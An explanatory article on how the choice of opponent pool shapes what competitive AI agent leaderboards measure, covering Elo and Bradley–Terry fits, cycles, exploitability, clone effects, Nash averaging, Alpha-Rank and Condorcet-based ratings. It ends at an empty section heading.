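# How the choice of opponents determines what competitive agent leaderboards measure

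## What a competitive leaderboard scores

A competitive leaderboard ranks agents by the results of games they play against each other. An agent is any program that chooses moves, such as a chess engine, a poker bot, a neural network trained to play StarCraft, or a language model that reads a position as text and answers with a move. The method comes from human chess, where the United States Chess Federation adopted the physicist Arpad Elo's rating system in 1960, and AI researchers later borrowed it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play each other at ten games, including chess, checkers, poker and a word-association game.

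A model that answers 430 of 500 exam questions correctly scores 86%, whoever else sits the exam. In a game, however, an agent's performance depends on who the opponent is, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) points out. A Go program that wins 70% of its games may be excellent or hopeless, depending on whom it played. Every score on a competitive leaderboard therefore depends on both the agent and its opponent pool, meaning the set of agents it plays and how often it plays each.

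### Win rates and ratings

A competitive leaderboard starts from a table of win rates. The table below, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), covers the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The value version of AlphaGo uses a network that judges positions, and the policy version uses a network that proposes moves. Each cell shows the share of games that the row program won against the column program.

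| | AlphaGo, value version | AlphaGo, policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value version | – | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| AlphaGo, policy version | 0.3 | – | 1.0 |
| Zen | 0.6 | 0.0 | – |

The simplest way to turn this into a ranking is to average each row. The policy version comes first with 0.65, the value version second with 0.55 and Zen last with 0.30. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* that such an average assumes an agent is equally likely to meet every opponent on the list. The policy version ranks first because of its perfect record against Zen. Without Zen in the pool, it drops behind the value version, which beats it in seven games out of ten, even though neither program has changed.

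Plain averages also become unfair when agents have played different opponents, as they usually have. Elo's system deals with this by giving each agent one number, its rating r, and tying differences in rating to chances of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

If agent i is rated 1600 and agent j is rated 1400, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.32, so the formula gives i a 1/1.32 chance of winning, or about 76%. A 100-point gap gives the higher-rated agent a 64% chance, and equal ratings give each agent 50%. A draw usually counts as half a win.

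In the classic procedure, the ratings change after every game. The winner gains a fixed factor, often 16 or 32 points, times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win) and the result the formula predicted. With a factor of 32, an agent rated 1600 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1400 and loses about 24 if it is beaten. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed separately, gives each agent a positive strength γ and sets the chance that i beats j at γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). With r = 400 × log10(γ), this is the same as the Elo formula. But a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the recorded games at once and finds the strengths that make those results most likely, so the order of the games does not matter. This suits programs, which don't change between games unless somebody edits them. Game Arena fits its ratings this way and then converts them to the Elo scale.

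Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change the result, and the zero point has to come from outside the formula. Jones set zero at perfect play in Hex, a board game for which a program exists that plays small boards perfectly. Most games have no such program. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of a group of unchanged baseline models fixed, so that new entrants do not shift the scale. Without a shared reference like these, a rating of 1500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a rating of 1500 on another.

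Unlike an average, a rating predicts results between agents that have never played each other. The prediction assumes that rating differences add up. If A beats B in 64% of games and B beats C in 64%, each gap is 100 points, so the gap between A and C must be 200 points, and the formula can only predict that A beats C in 76% of games.

### Cycles, best responses and exploitability

The three Go programs violate the assumption because their results form a cycle: the value version usually beats the policy version, the policy version always beats Zen, and Zen usually beats the value version. No three ratings can reproduce this cycle, because each program would need a higher rating than the one it beats. When Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to a larger group of Go programs that included these three, the ratings gave the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version, although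 it had won 30% of their games.

Rock–paper–scissors is the extreme case. Three agents that always play rock, always paper and always scissors have identical records against each other, so they receive identical ratings, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair even though one agent in each pair always wins. Game theorists call a game transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, which rules out cycles. In a transitive game, a single ranking at least gets the order right. For games with cycles, other measures are worth considering, and game theory supplies most of the vocabulary for describing them. Rock–paper–scissors is enough to introduce that vocabulary, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

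A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. Paper is the best response to an agent that always plays rock. The definition also applies when the opponent mixes its moves or is drawn at random from a pool of agents. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and that a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, averaging 0.3 per game, while rock averages −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Paper is still the best response, although it averages 1 per game against pure rock.

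A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. For a symmetric game like rock–paper–scissors, that value is zero.

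Exploitability is how much worse an agent does against the best response to its strategy than equilibrium play is guaranteed to do. The agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, and the 50–30–20 mixer has 0.3. The agent that always plays rock has 1, the maximum, because an opponent that always plays paper wins every game. In chess, Go or full-scale poker, nobody can calculate the exact best response, so researchers search for an opponent that beats the agent and report how much it wins by, which gives a lower limit on exploitability.

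Exploitability also can't always distinguish a strong player from a weak one. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both are maximally exploitable because each always loses to its best response, but the first is clearly the better player. The paper suggests also considering how hard the winning line is to learn. This is a sensible addition, but the difficulty depends on who is learning, so it brings back the choice of opponent that exploitability was supposed to remove.

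### Kinds of opponent pool

A latest-opponent pool contains only the current versions of the competing agents, while a historical pool also contains saved past versions. A population-based pool contains a deliberately varied set of agents, with different roles, training methods or authors.

Two training methods correspond closely to the first two of these pools. In self-play, an agent learns by playing against itself, in the simplest form against its most recent version. Each new version has to beat only the one before it, which works well in a transitive game but can lead the agent to cycle through the same strategies in other games. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about its StarCraft agent, illustrates this with rock–paper–scissors. An agent that favours rock is replaced by one that favours paper, then by one that favours scissors, and eventually by one that favours rock again. Each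 version improves on the one before it, but there is no overall progress.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. If the opponent has played rock once and paper once, the best response is still paper, whereas simple self-play would already have switched to scissors. The players' moves keep changing, but in two-player zero-sum games their average strategies over the whole history approach a Nash equilibrium.

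Training schemes in use often fall between the two. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one with an adjustable setting. At one end the learner plays only its latest version, at the other it plays all past versions equally often, and in between it plays a recent stretch of them. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) instead picks the latest version with a set probability and otherwise chooses evenly among the earlier ones. So "trained against past versions" can mean quite different things, and how often the learner plays each opponent matters as much as which opponents are included.

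Pools also differ in whether their members change. A frozen pool keeps the same members. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AAArena, a benchmark with a frozen pool of 1,920 programs that human contestants wrote for past editions of a student programming contest at Tsinghua University. The programs are spread over 12 games, and their ratings stay fixed while a new agent plays them. Game Arena has a moving pool, which agents enter and leave. When a new language model arrives, the scheduler pairs it with every model still eligible to play.

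With a frozen pool, scores from March and November are measured against the same opponents. But developers can tune an agent to those opponents, and once an agent beats every opponent in the pool, the pool can't measure further improvement. A moving pool stays difficult as the field improves, but an agent's rating can change even when the agent doesn't, because it happens to beat a new entrant or because a third of the entrants are now near-copies of one model.

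### What a ranking may be meant to estimate

People who consult a leaderboard usually want to know how good an agent is. There are at least four things they could mean.

A leaderboard can score an agent's average result against a stated population of opponents. For agent i, this is the sum over all opponents j of w_j × P(i beats j), where w_j is the share of games played against j. This average is a good measure if the population is stated and the reader cares about results against it. For example, a company that will field a poker bot against one website's customers cares about the bot's average result against those customers.

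The other three are kinds of robustness, a term that is ambiguous unless the kind is specified. Retention is how well an agent does against past opponents, especially its own earlier versions. Generalization is how well it does against held-out opponents, which it never met in training or tuning. Worst-case robustness is how well it does against a best response, an opponent built to beat it, and is usually measured by exploitability. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, uses a separate measure for each of the four: Elo against a set of test agents, the lowest win rate against any past version, results against held-out agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and the exploitability of the whole group of trained agents. This choice suggests that no single measure can replace the others.

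An agent can have a high average return and still be easy to exploit, or the reverse. Suppose 60% of a population always plays rock, 20% always plays paper and 20% always plays scissors. An agent that always plays paper averages 0.4 per game against this population, and no strategy does better, but it is as exploitable as an agent can be. The equilibrium player, which no opponent can exploit, averages zero against the same population. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) concludes that neither measure is generally sufficient alone, and that a good agent should both earn a high return and be hard to exploit.

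An agent can have a perfect record against its current opponents and still fail at retention. In the self-play cycle, the scissors agent wins every game against its predecessor, paper, and loses every game against rock, the version before that. Retention also does not ensure generalization. An agent may beat all forty of its saved versions and still lose to an unfamiliar opponent that plays an opening none of them used. Good results against unfamiliar opponents, in turn, do not establish how the agent would perform in the worst case, because those opponents were not designed to beat this agent in particular.

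Only one connection among the four is firm. An agent's average result over a pool of opponents can never be lower than its result against its toughest opponent, so an agent with low exploitability won't lose by much on average against any pool, including untested ones. Low exploitability doesn't determine how much the agent will win from weak or careless players, which can decide the order at the top of a leaderboard with many weak entrants.

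### Opponents for training and opponents for scoring

Developers choose opponents both to train an agent and to score it, and the two choices have different purposes. A training opponent is useful if playing it improves the agent, even if the opponent is weak or atypical. For example, an exploiter, which is trained only to find the weaknesses of one other agent or pool of agents, may lose to almost every other agent and still be the most useful opponent to train against. A scoring opponent is useful if it represents the opponents we want to know about.

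A rule for choosing opponents can work well for training but poorly for scoring. Zhang and colleagues describe a training rule that gives each opponent a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against that opponent and p is positive. If p is 2, an opponent that the learner beats 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.01, and one it beats only 20% of the time gets 0.64, so the learner meets the harder opponent 64 times as often. This makes sense for training, but it would be an odd way to score agents, because each agent would face a mixture weighted toward the opponents it does worst against, and no two agents would take the same test.

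Overlap between practice opponents and evaluation opponents changes what a score means, even when the scoring is done correctly. AAArena sets separate limits for practice and evaluation. By default, an AI agent developing a game program may play 128 practice matches against opponents it chooses, with detailed replays, and may request 16 evaluations against the complete pool, of which the best counts. Using the complete pool makes the comparison between programs fair, but each evaluation also returns the result against every opponent, and the agent can revise its program before requesting the next one. First place therefore means that the program beats these archived opponents after a chance to prepare for them. Measuring how it would do against an unfamiliar opponent would require withholding a few programs from the agent during development.

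## How the opponent pool enters a rating

An average win rate depends on the opponent pool. A rating seems to depend on it less, because the formula takes each opponent's strength into account. The equation that every fitted rating satisfies determines how much the rating still depends on the pool.

### Expected wins equal actual wins

Suppose agents i and j have played n_ij games, and i has won w_ij of them. Let s_i be the natural logarithm of agent i's Bradley–Terry strength, which equals its Elo rating divided by about 174. The model gives i this chance of beating j:

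p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

To make the recorded results as likely as possible, the fit maximizes their log-likelihood, a sum over all pairs of agents:

L = Σ (w_ij ln p_ij + w_ji ln p_ji)

At the maximum, a tiny change in s_i has no effect on L. Raising s_i increases ln p_ij at the rate 1 − p_ij and lowers ln p_ji at the rate p_ij, so for every agent i:

Σ_j [w_ij (1 − p_ij) − w_ji p_ij] = 0

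Since w_ij and w_ji add up to n_ij, this simplifies to:

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij p_ij

The left side is the number of games agent i won, and the right side is the number its rating predicts, given the opponents it played. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this equality the retrodictive criterion. The derivation doesn't assume that the model describes the game correctly, so the fitted ratings match every agent's total wins even when they predict individual pairings badly.

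In a complete, balanced round robin, where every pair plays the same number of games, Bradley–Terry ratings put agents in exactly the same order as their average win rates over the pool and change only the spacing between them. Suppose agent i has a higher fitted rating than agent k. The formula then gives i a better chance than k against every opponent they share, and a better than even chance against k itself, so i has more expected wins than k. Because each agent's expected wins equal its actual wins, i also has more actual wins.

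The equation also uses only each agent's total, not which opponents it beat. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results would still leave each agent with one win from those games, so no rating would change. A win over the leader adds as much to an agent's total as a win over the agent in last place. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which trains agents for a card game, describes its round-robin rating as showing who wins the most games "against this field", and finds that counting matches won instead can reverse the order of two agents.

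Sometimes no finite ratings satisfy the equation. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) recounts that finite ratings exist unless the agents can be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. An undefeated newcomer, for example, has no finite rating until the pool includes an opponent that beats it.

### Uneven schedules

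Many leaderboards don't use a full round robin. In the preliminary table for the strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026), the language models had played between 3 and 15 matches each, against different mixes of opponents. The paper therefore supplements points per match with a Bradley–Terry fit, which accounts for opponent strength, but treats the fit only as a check for gross distortion because there were so few matches.

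The fit corrects for the schedule through n_ij. An agent that has played mostly strong opponents has fewer expected wins at any given rating, so it needs a higher rating for its expected wins to match its actual wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth express the correction as a number of "effective matches". If an agent has played 15 games against an opponent it should beat 30% of the time and 5 against one it should beat 70% of the time, its expected wins are 4.5 + 3.5 = 8. Its average chance of winning across the two opponents, counting each equally, is 50%, and at that rate it would expect 8 wins from 16 games. Its 20 games therefore count as 16 effective matches. If it has won 8, its raw win rate is 40%, but its win rate over effective matches is 50%, the same as an even schedule would have given.

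This works if the model is right. If it isn't, the ratings depend on the schedule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the fit is then the model's closest approximation to the true win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it meets. An error on a pair that plays ten times as often as another therefore counts ten times as much.

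Even with only three agents, the choice of which pairs play can put any of them first or last. Suppose that agent R beats S, S beats P and P beats R, each 80% of the time. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo points. If every pair plays except R and P, the fitted ratings put R 241 points above S and S 241 points above P. The Elo formula then gives R a 94% chance of beating P, although R would win only 20% of those games. If the missing pair is R and S instead, the order is S, P, R, and if it is S and P, the order is P, R, S.

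Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, use chains like these to prove the general result that any fixed schedule connecting all the players leads to one set of final Elo ratings. Unless rating gaps add up exactly, however, some other schedule leads to a different set. Playing more games only brings the ratings closer to the values that the schedule determines. Many ladders also pair players with similar ratings, so the schedule changes as the ratings do. The paper offers this as an explanation for earlier findings that such ratings may never settle.

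### Clones in a balanced round robin

A balanced round robin removes this problem, but the pool still influences ratings because developers decide how many agents of each kind to enter. If a fourth agent, M, joins one copy each of R, P and S and beats each of them 55% of the time, it averages 55%. R wins 80% against S, 20% against P and 45% against M, so it averages 48.3%, as do P and S.

Now suppose someone enters three clones of S, and clones split their games with each other evenly. R then has six opponents, four of which are S or its clones, so its average is (4 × 80 + 20 + 45)/6, or 64.2%. The table shows the averages for this pool and for the pools with three clones of P or R instead.

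| Pool | R | P | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 48.3% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Three clones of S added | 64.2% | 34.2% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| Three clones of P added | 34.2% | 49.2% | 64.2% | 55.0% |
| Three clones of R added | 49.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% | 55.0% |

The choice of which agent to clone determines which specialist ranks first. One extra copy of S, rather than three, is enough to raise R to 56.3% and put it ahead of M.

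Elo ratings do not help, because in a round robin they follow the average win rates. Fitted to the pool with three clones of S, they put R 57 points above M and 187 points above P. The 187-point gap implies that R has a 75% chance of beating P, but R loses 80% of its games to P and 55% of its games to M. R is the best agent against a pool made up mostly of S, but its first place is weak evidence of how it would do against other opponents.

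Balduzzi and colleagues warn that adding copies of an agent to the pool can inflate the ratings of agents that beat it. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating clone-invariant if adding a copy of an agent leaves all existing ratings unchanged, and notes that neither the average win rate nor Elo has this property. Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium instead of counting entries, has it in two-player zero-sum games.

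Clones can be unintentional and inexact, as when a developer enters five training checkpoints of one model. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) simulated a similar case with eight agents ranked on a series of tasks. It added eight near-copies, each placed directly above or below its original in every task's ranking, and checked how well various methods recovered the order of the original eight. Errors generally rose when the near-copies were added, though some of the increase may be due to the larger pool, since sixteen agents need more comparisons than eight.

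### Errors without a cycle

Clones can distort a rating's predictions even when the agents have a clear order and there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, a fitted Elo rating gives A a 78% chance of beating C, which is too low but not absurd. The paper finds that with ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because A and C now play almost all their games against B and do about equally well in them. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the figure implied by A's 55% against B and B's 52% against C. The order stays correct, but the rating increasingly understates A's advantage over C.

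Elo can also put players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above one half, so the only sensible order is 1, 2, 3. Suppose γ is 55% and δ is 90%. Player 1 averages 55%, while player 2 averages (45 + 90)/2, or 67.5%. Elo therefore ranks player 2 first and predicts that it will beat player 1, even though it usually loses to player 1. In general, player 2 comes first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1, which is impossible once γ reaches two thirds.

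Like M, player 1 beats everyone by a little, but player 2 overtakes it by beating player 3, a weak opponent, by a lot. Removing player 3 from the pool restores the correct order, while adding copies of player 3 increases player 2's lead. Bertrand and colleagues distinguish transitive games from additive ones, in which the rating gaps also add up. Elo needs additivity, the stronger property, but many games described as transitive, perhaps including chess, may not be additive.

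### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to divide any complete table of win rates into a part that ratings can express and a remainder. Start by converting each win rate into the rating gap that would predict it:

a_ij = 400 × log10(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

A 50% win rate becomes 0, 55% becomes 35 and 80% becomes 241. Next, give each agent the average of its row, r_i, counting 0 for the agent against itself. Every entry then splits in two:

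a_ij = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij

The first term is the transitive part, which a list of ratings can reproduce. The second is the cyclic part, the average over all agents k of a_ij + a_jk + a_ki, which is the sum of the gaps around a triangle. If gaps add up, every such sum is zero, the cyclic part vanishes and Elo's predictions are exact. Otherwise, no set of Elo ratings can reproduce the table.

For R, P, S and M, the transitive part puts M 35 points above the other three, which are level. The cyclic part contains the 241-point advantages of R over S, S over P and P over R, and is zero for M. The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, because this part can be nonzero in a game that has no cycle. In the three-player game with probabilities of 55% and 90%, for example, the sum around the triangle is 382 points.

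Balduzzi and colleagues use the cyclic part to extend Elo. In the simplest version of their multidimensional Elo, each agent has a rating and also a pair of numbers, u and v, which act as its position on a plane. With ratings on the natural logarithmic scale, the predicted chance that i beats j is:

p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j + u_i v_j − v_i u_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The extra term depends on the angle between the two positions as seen from the centre of the plane. It favours i if j lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. R, S and P fit on a circle in that order, a third of a turn apart, so each has an advantage over the next. M is at the centre, where the extra term is always zero. With these positions, the model reproduces all the win rates in the example exactly.

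On eight Go programs, including two versions of AlphaGo and Zen, the extra term in multidimensional Elo reduced the error in predicted win rates (the square root of the summed squared errors) from 0.85 to 0.35. Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings among the AlphaGo versions and Zen. Multidimensional Elo predicts all three correctly, and its estimate that the value version beats the policy version 72% of the time is close to the actual 70%. Some improvement was inevitable, because the larger model uses three numbers per agent to describe a table with only 28 pairings.

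Predicting unseen results is a harder test for a model. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the entries in various tables and compared how well several models predicted them. One was their own model, which drops the separate rating and uses only positions on one or more planes. On an artificial, purely cyclic game, the typical error was about 28 percentage points for Elo, about 7 for multidimensional Elo, and close to zero for their model. On a game that fitted Elo's assumptions perfectly, Elo was almost exact, but multidimensional Elo's unneeded flexibility made it less accurate, with an error of about 5 points.

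Their model also produces a ranking when the points on its main plane describe a transitive game. Each agent then has a strength and a consistency, and a more consistent agent more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Adding consistency is enough to put players 1, 2 and 3 in the right order. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of win rates can be written as a sum of such planes, at most one of which is transitive. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same kind of decomposition into a statistical model for plain win–loss records. It argues that fitting a transitive model to cyclic data does the most damage with records of this kind.

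None of this makes a leaderboard independent of its pool. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues point out that clones can manipulate multidimensional Elo as well. In the example, adding three extra copies of S changes the row averages, and the transitive part now puts R 206 points above P. The true figure is 241 points in P's favour, so the cyclic part has to correct the difference by 447 points. The predictions for each pair can still be right, but the rating that a leaderboard would print changes with the pool.

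### The spinning top

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among the agents that actually compete. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general answer for games that people enjoy playing. They picture the strategies in such a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both ends.

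The argument rests partly on what makes games attractive. Players want practice to pay off, which requires a strong transitive element, and they want a choice of styles that counter each other, which produces cycles. As players improve, they learn to handle more styles, and skill decides more of the results. At the lowest skill levels, there are few ways to lose to everybody, so the shape narrows again.

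The paper also proves that enormous cycles exist. If each player can send the other n bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible, then the game contains 2^n strategies with any chosen pattern of wins and losses among them. In the proof, each strategy encodes its number in its opening moves, decodes the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and plays accordingly. Noughts and crosses allows about 5.6 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

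These strategies are peculiar because half of every arranged result is a player losing on purpose, and nobody would enter such a strategy in a competition. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape, so they looked for it in experiments on nine games, including Go on a 3 × 3 board, Connect Four and StarCraft. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, and added some that tried to lose. The StarCraft agents came from AlphaStar's training. The researchers then sorted the agents in each table into layers by repeatedly finding a Nash equilibrium and removing the agents it uses. A layer with many agents indicates a lot of cycling at that level.

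The layers were small at the top and bottom and largest in between, as the account predicts. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same spinning-top shape in human chess. Games designed for theoretical study behaved differently. In Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the layers kept growing as skill increased. The evidence is fairly broad, but the agents in these tables are a sample. Czarnecki and colleagues tried to cover each game's strategies evenly and acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee this, so a different way of generating agents could give a different profile.

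If the account is right, the pool should affect the order of mid-table agents most and the order of the strongest agents less. But even when the top is narrow, first place can depend on the pool. Players 1 and 2 in the earlier example form no cycle, yet which of them ranks higher depends on how heavily each beats a weaker player. A leaderboard on which the best agents play many weak ones can therefore get their order wrong without any cycles.

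### When the pool hardly matters

A defender of Elo can reply that most games are close enough to additive that the pool has little effect on the order. Suppose one set of ratings predicts every pairing to within 20 points, or about 3 percentage points in an even match. Then two agents more than 40 points apart keep their order in every balanced round robin, however many clones enter, because the higher-rated agent has the better chance against every other opponent and is favored when the two meet. Only agents within 40 points of each other can change places, and many leaderboards couldn't separate those reliably anyway.

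The reply is sound for games that meet the condition. R, P and S are far from meeting it, with departures of 241 points. Real games fall between these two cases. In Bertrand and colleagues' analysis of online records, chess between strong players was closer to transitive than StarCraft.

Theory alone can't determine how cyclic a particular leaderboard is. The proof of long cycles in Go shows that they exist among all possible strategies, but not whether any submitted program belongs to one. The ratings can't show this either, because fitting them assumes that rating gaps add up. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan propose a measure that compares the size of the cyclic part with that of the transitive part. A value above 1 means that cycles dominate. Calculating it requires a reliable win rate for every pair of agents, which few competitions have.

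Even a complete table describes only the agents in it. For a pool with one copy each of R, P, S and M, the measure is 2.9. It drops to 1.4 with four copies of S and to 0.84 with ten. A value of 0.84 classifies the pool as mainly transitive, although R, P and S still beat each other in a cycle 80% of the time.

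## Ratings designed to withstand clones and cycles

Average win rates and Elo ratings depend on how many copies of each agent are in the pool. Several other methods use the results to decide how much each opponent should count.

### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, treats the table of results as a game. Two imaginary players each choose an agent from the table, or a mixture of agents, and each wants its choice to beat the other's. The calculation has three steps:

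1. Convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the rating gap from the previous section on a different scale.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

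Agent i's score is Σ_j A_ij q_j, where A_ij is the log-odds of agent i beating agent j and q_j is agent j's weight in the equilibrium.

In the previous section's cycle, R beats S, S beats P and P beats R, each 80% of the time. The equilibrium gives each agent a third of the weight, and all three score 0, equivalent to a 50% win rate. If someone enters a second copy of S, any split of S's third between the two copies is still an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy rule gives each copy a sixth. Their combined weight is still a third, so no score changes, whereas a plain average of the log-odds would put R first.

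Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies of an agent never changes the scores under Nash averaging. They also prove that if rating gaps add up perfectly, as Elo assumes, all the weight goes to the highest-rated agent, or to several if they tie. In that case, Nash averaging measures how each agent does against the best one.

When M, which beats R, P and S 55% of the time, joins the table, it is the best choice for both imaginary players. It therefore gets all the weight, and every agent's score depends only on its games against M. M scores 50% and the other three score 45%. Extra copies of R, P or S get no weight, and extra copies of M split M's weight. Three clones of S were enough to put R first on average win rate, but they have no effect here.

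The drawback is that R, P and S tie, because the games they play against each other no longer count. A fifth agent that lost 99% of its games to R, P and S but won 45% against M would tie with them too.

### Opponents outside the table

Suppose an agent X, which nobody has entered, would beat M 95% of the time. The results among R, P, S and M don't depend on X, so any score calculated from them doesn't either, and M stays first with 50%. The equilibrium can give weight only to agents in the table, and a thousand more copies of those agents would add no information about X.

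If X enters and also beats R, P and S 60% of the time, all the weight moves from M to X. R, P and S then score 40%, and M drops from first to last with 5%. If R, P and S each beat X 70% of the time instead, no agent beats all the others, so the equilibrium gives weight to all five and each scores 50%.

The guarantee for an agent at the top of a Nash average covers only mixtures of the agents in the table, so it is weaker than worst-case robustness. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data and expect it to work best with a diverse set of agents. The other methods in this section have the same limitation because they all work from recorded results. Although invariance to copies protects a rating from redundant opponents, it doesn't correct for opponents missing from the data.

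### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank replaces the equilibrium with an evolutionary process in a population whose members all start with the same strategy. From time to time, one member switches to another strategy chosen at random from the table. The new strategy usually takes over if it does better than the current one when the two play each other, and usually dies out if it does worse. A strategy's score is the share of time the population spends on it in the long run.

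Suppose for simplicity that a new strategy takes over the population exactly when it beats the current one. With R, P, S and M in the table, the population eventually reaches M and stays there, because M beats the other three. Without M, the population cycles through R, P and S, spending a third of its time on each.

The method can handle cycles and games with many players, but Marris and colleagues note that it is not clone-invariant. If a second copy of S is added to the cycle, two of the three possible newcomers beat P, instead of one out of two, while only one still beats R and only one beats each copy of S. The population therefore leaves P twice as quickly as it leaves R or S. It now spends 40% of its time on R, 40% on the two copies of S together and 20% on P.

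### Results as ballots

Voting methods treat each result as a ballot. A two-player game ranks the winner above the loser, and a seven-player game can rank all seven players. When agents are tested on separate tasks, each task ranks the agents by their scores. A Condorcet winner is an agent that would win a majority vote against each of the others. In a two-player game, such an agent beats every other agent more than half the time, as M does. Many voting rules always put a Condorcet winner first, so adding clones of R, P or S cannot displace M under those rules.

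The rules differ when there is no Condorcet winner. The Kemeny–Young rule chooses the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise comparisons on the ballots. Maximal lotteries finds an equilibrium, much like Nash averaging, but its payoff for each pair of agents is the number of ballots that prefer the first agent minus the number that prefer the second.

Elo can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, as with player 1 in the previous section. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five ballots. Two rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but Elo ranks A first because A is above B on every ballot.

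Soft Condorcet Optimization corrects this by changing what the fit minimizes. It gives each agent a rating θ, and for every result in which agent a beat agent b it adds this penalty:

1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

The penalty is close to 0 if a is rated well above b and close to 1 if a is rated well below. The constant τ controls how sharply it shifts between these values. The total is therefore a smooth approximation to the number of results that contradict the ranking. In an Elo fit, the penalty for an upset has no upper limit, so the ratings have to match win rates as well as the order.

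The paper proves that if there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings with the lowest total penalty place it at the top of the permitted range. Those ratings can be difficult to find, because the standard method of adjusting them in small steps may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Across 12,680 sets of ballots, grouped by number of candidates, this method put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time in every group with up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time with more than 500.

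Soft Condorcet Optimization also copes well with incomplete schedules. In simulated tournaments among 20 agents, it recovered the true order more accurately than the other methods when at least 59% of pairs had never met, although Elo was about as good when the schedule was random. Lanctot and colleagues then tested it on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game. Each game allows 21 pairwise comparisons, and a random ranking would get about 10.5 wrong. On games not used to fit the ratings, Soft Condorcet Optimization got about 8.1 wrong, slightly fewer than Elo's 8.3.

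Clones can still decide first place when there is no Condorcet winner. In the R, P, S cycle, the orders R–S–P, S–P–R and P–R–S each contradict one of the three pairings, so Kemeny–Young ties them. With a second copy of S, R–S–S–P still contradicts only one pairing, while each of the others contradicts two, so R comes first. Soft Condorcet Optimization approximates this rule and is exposed to the same effect.

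### Deviation ratings

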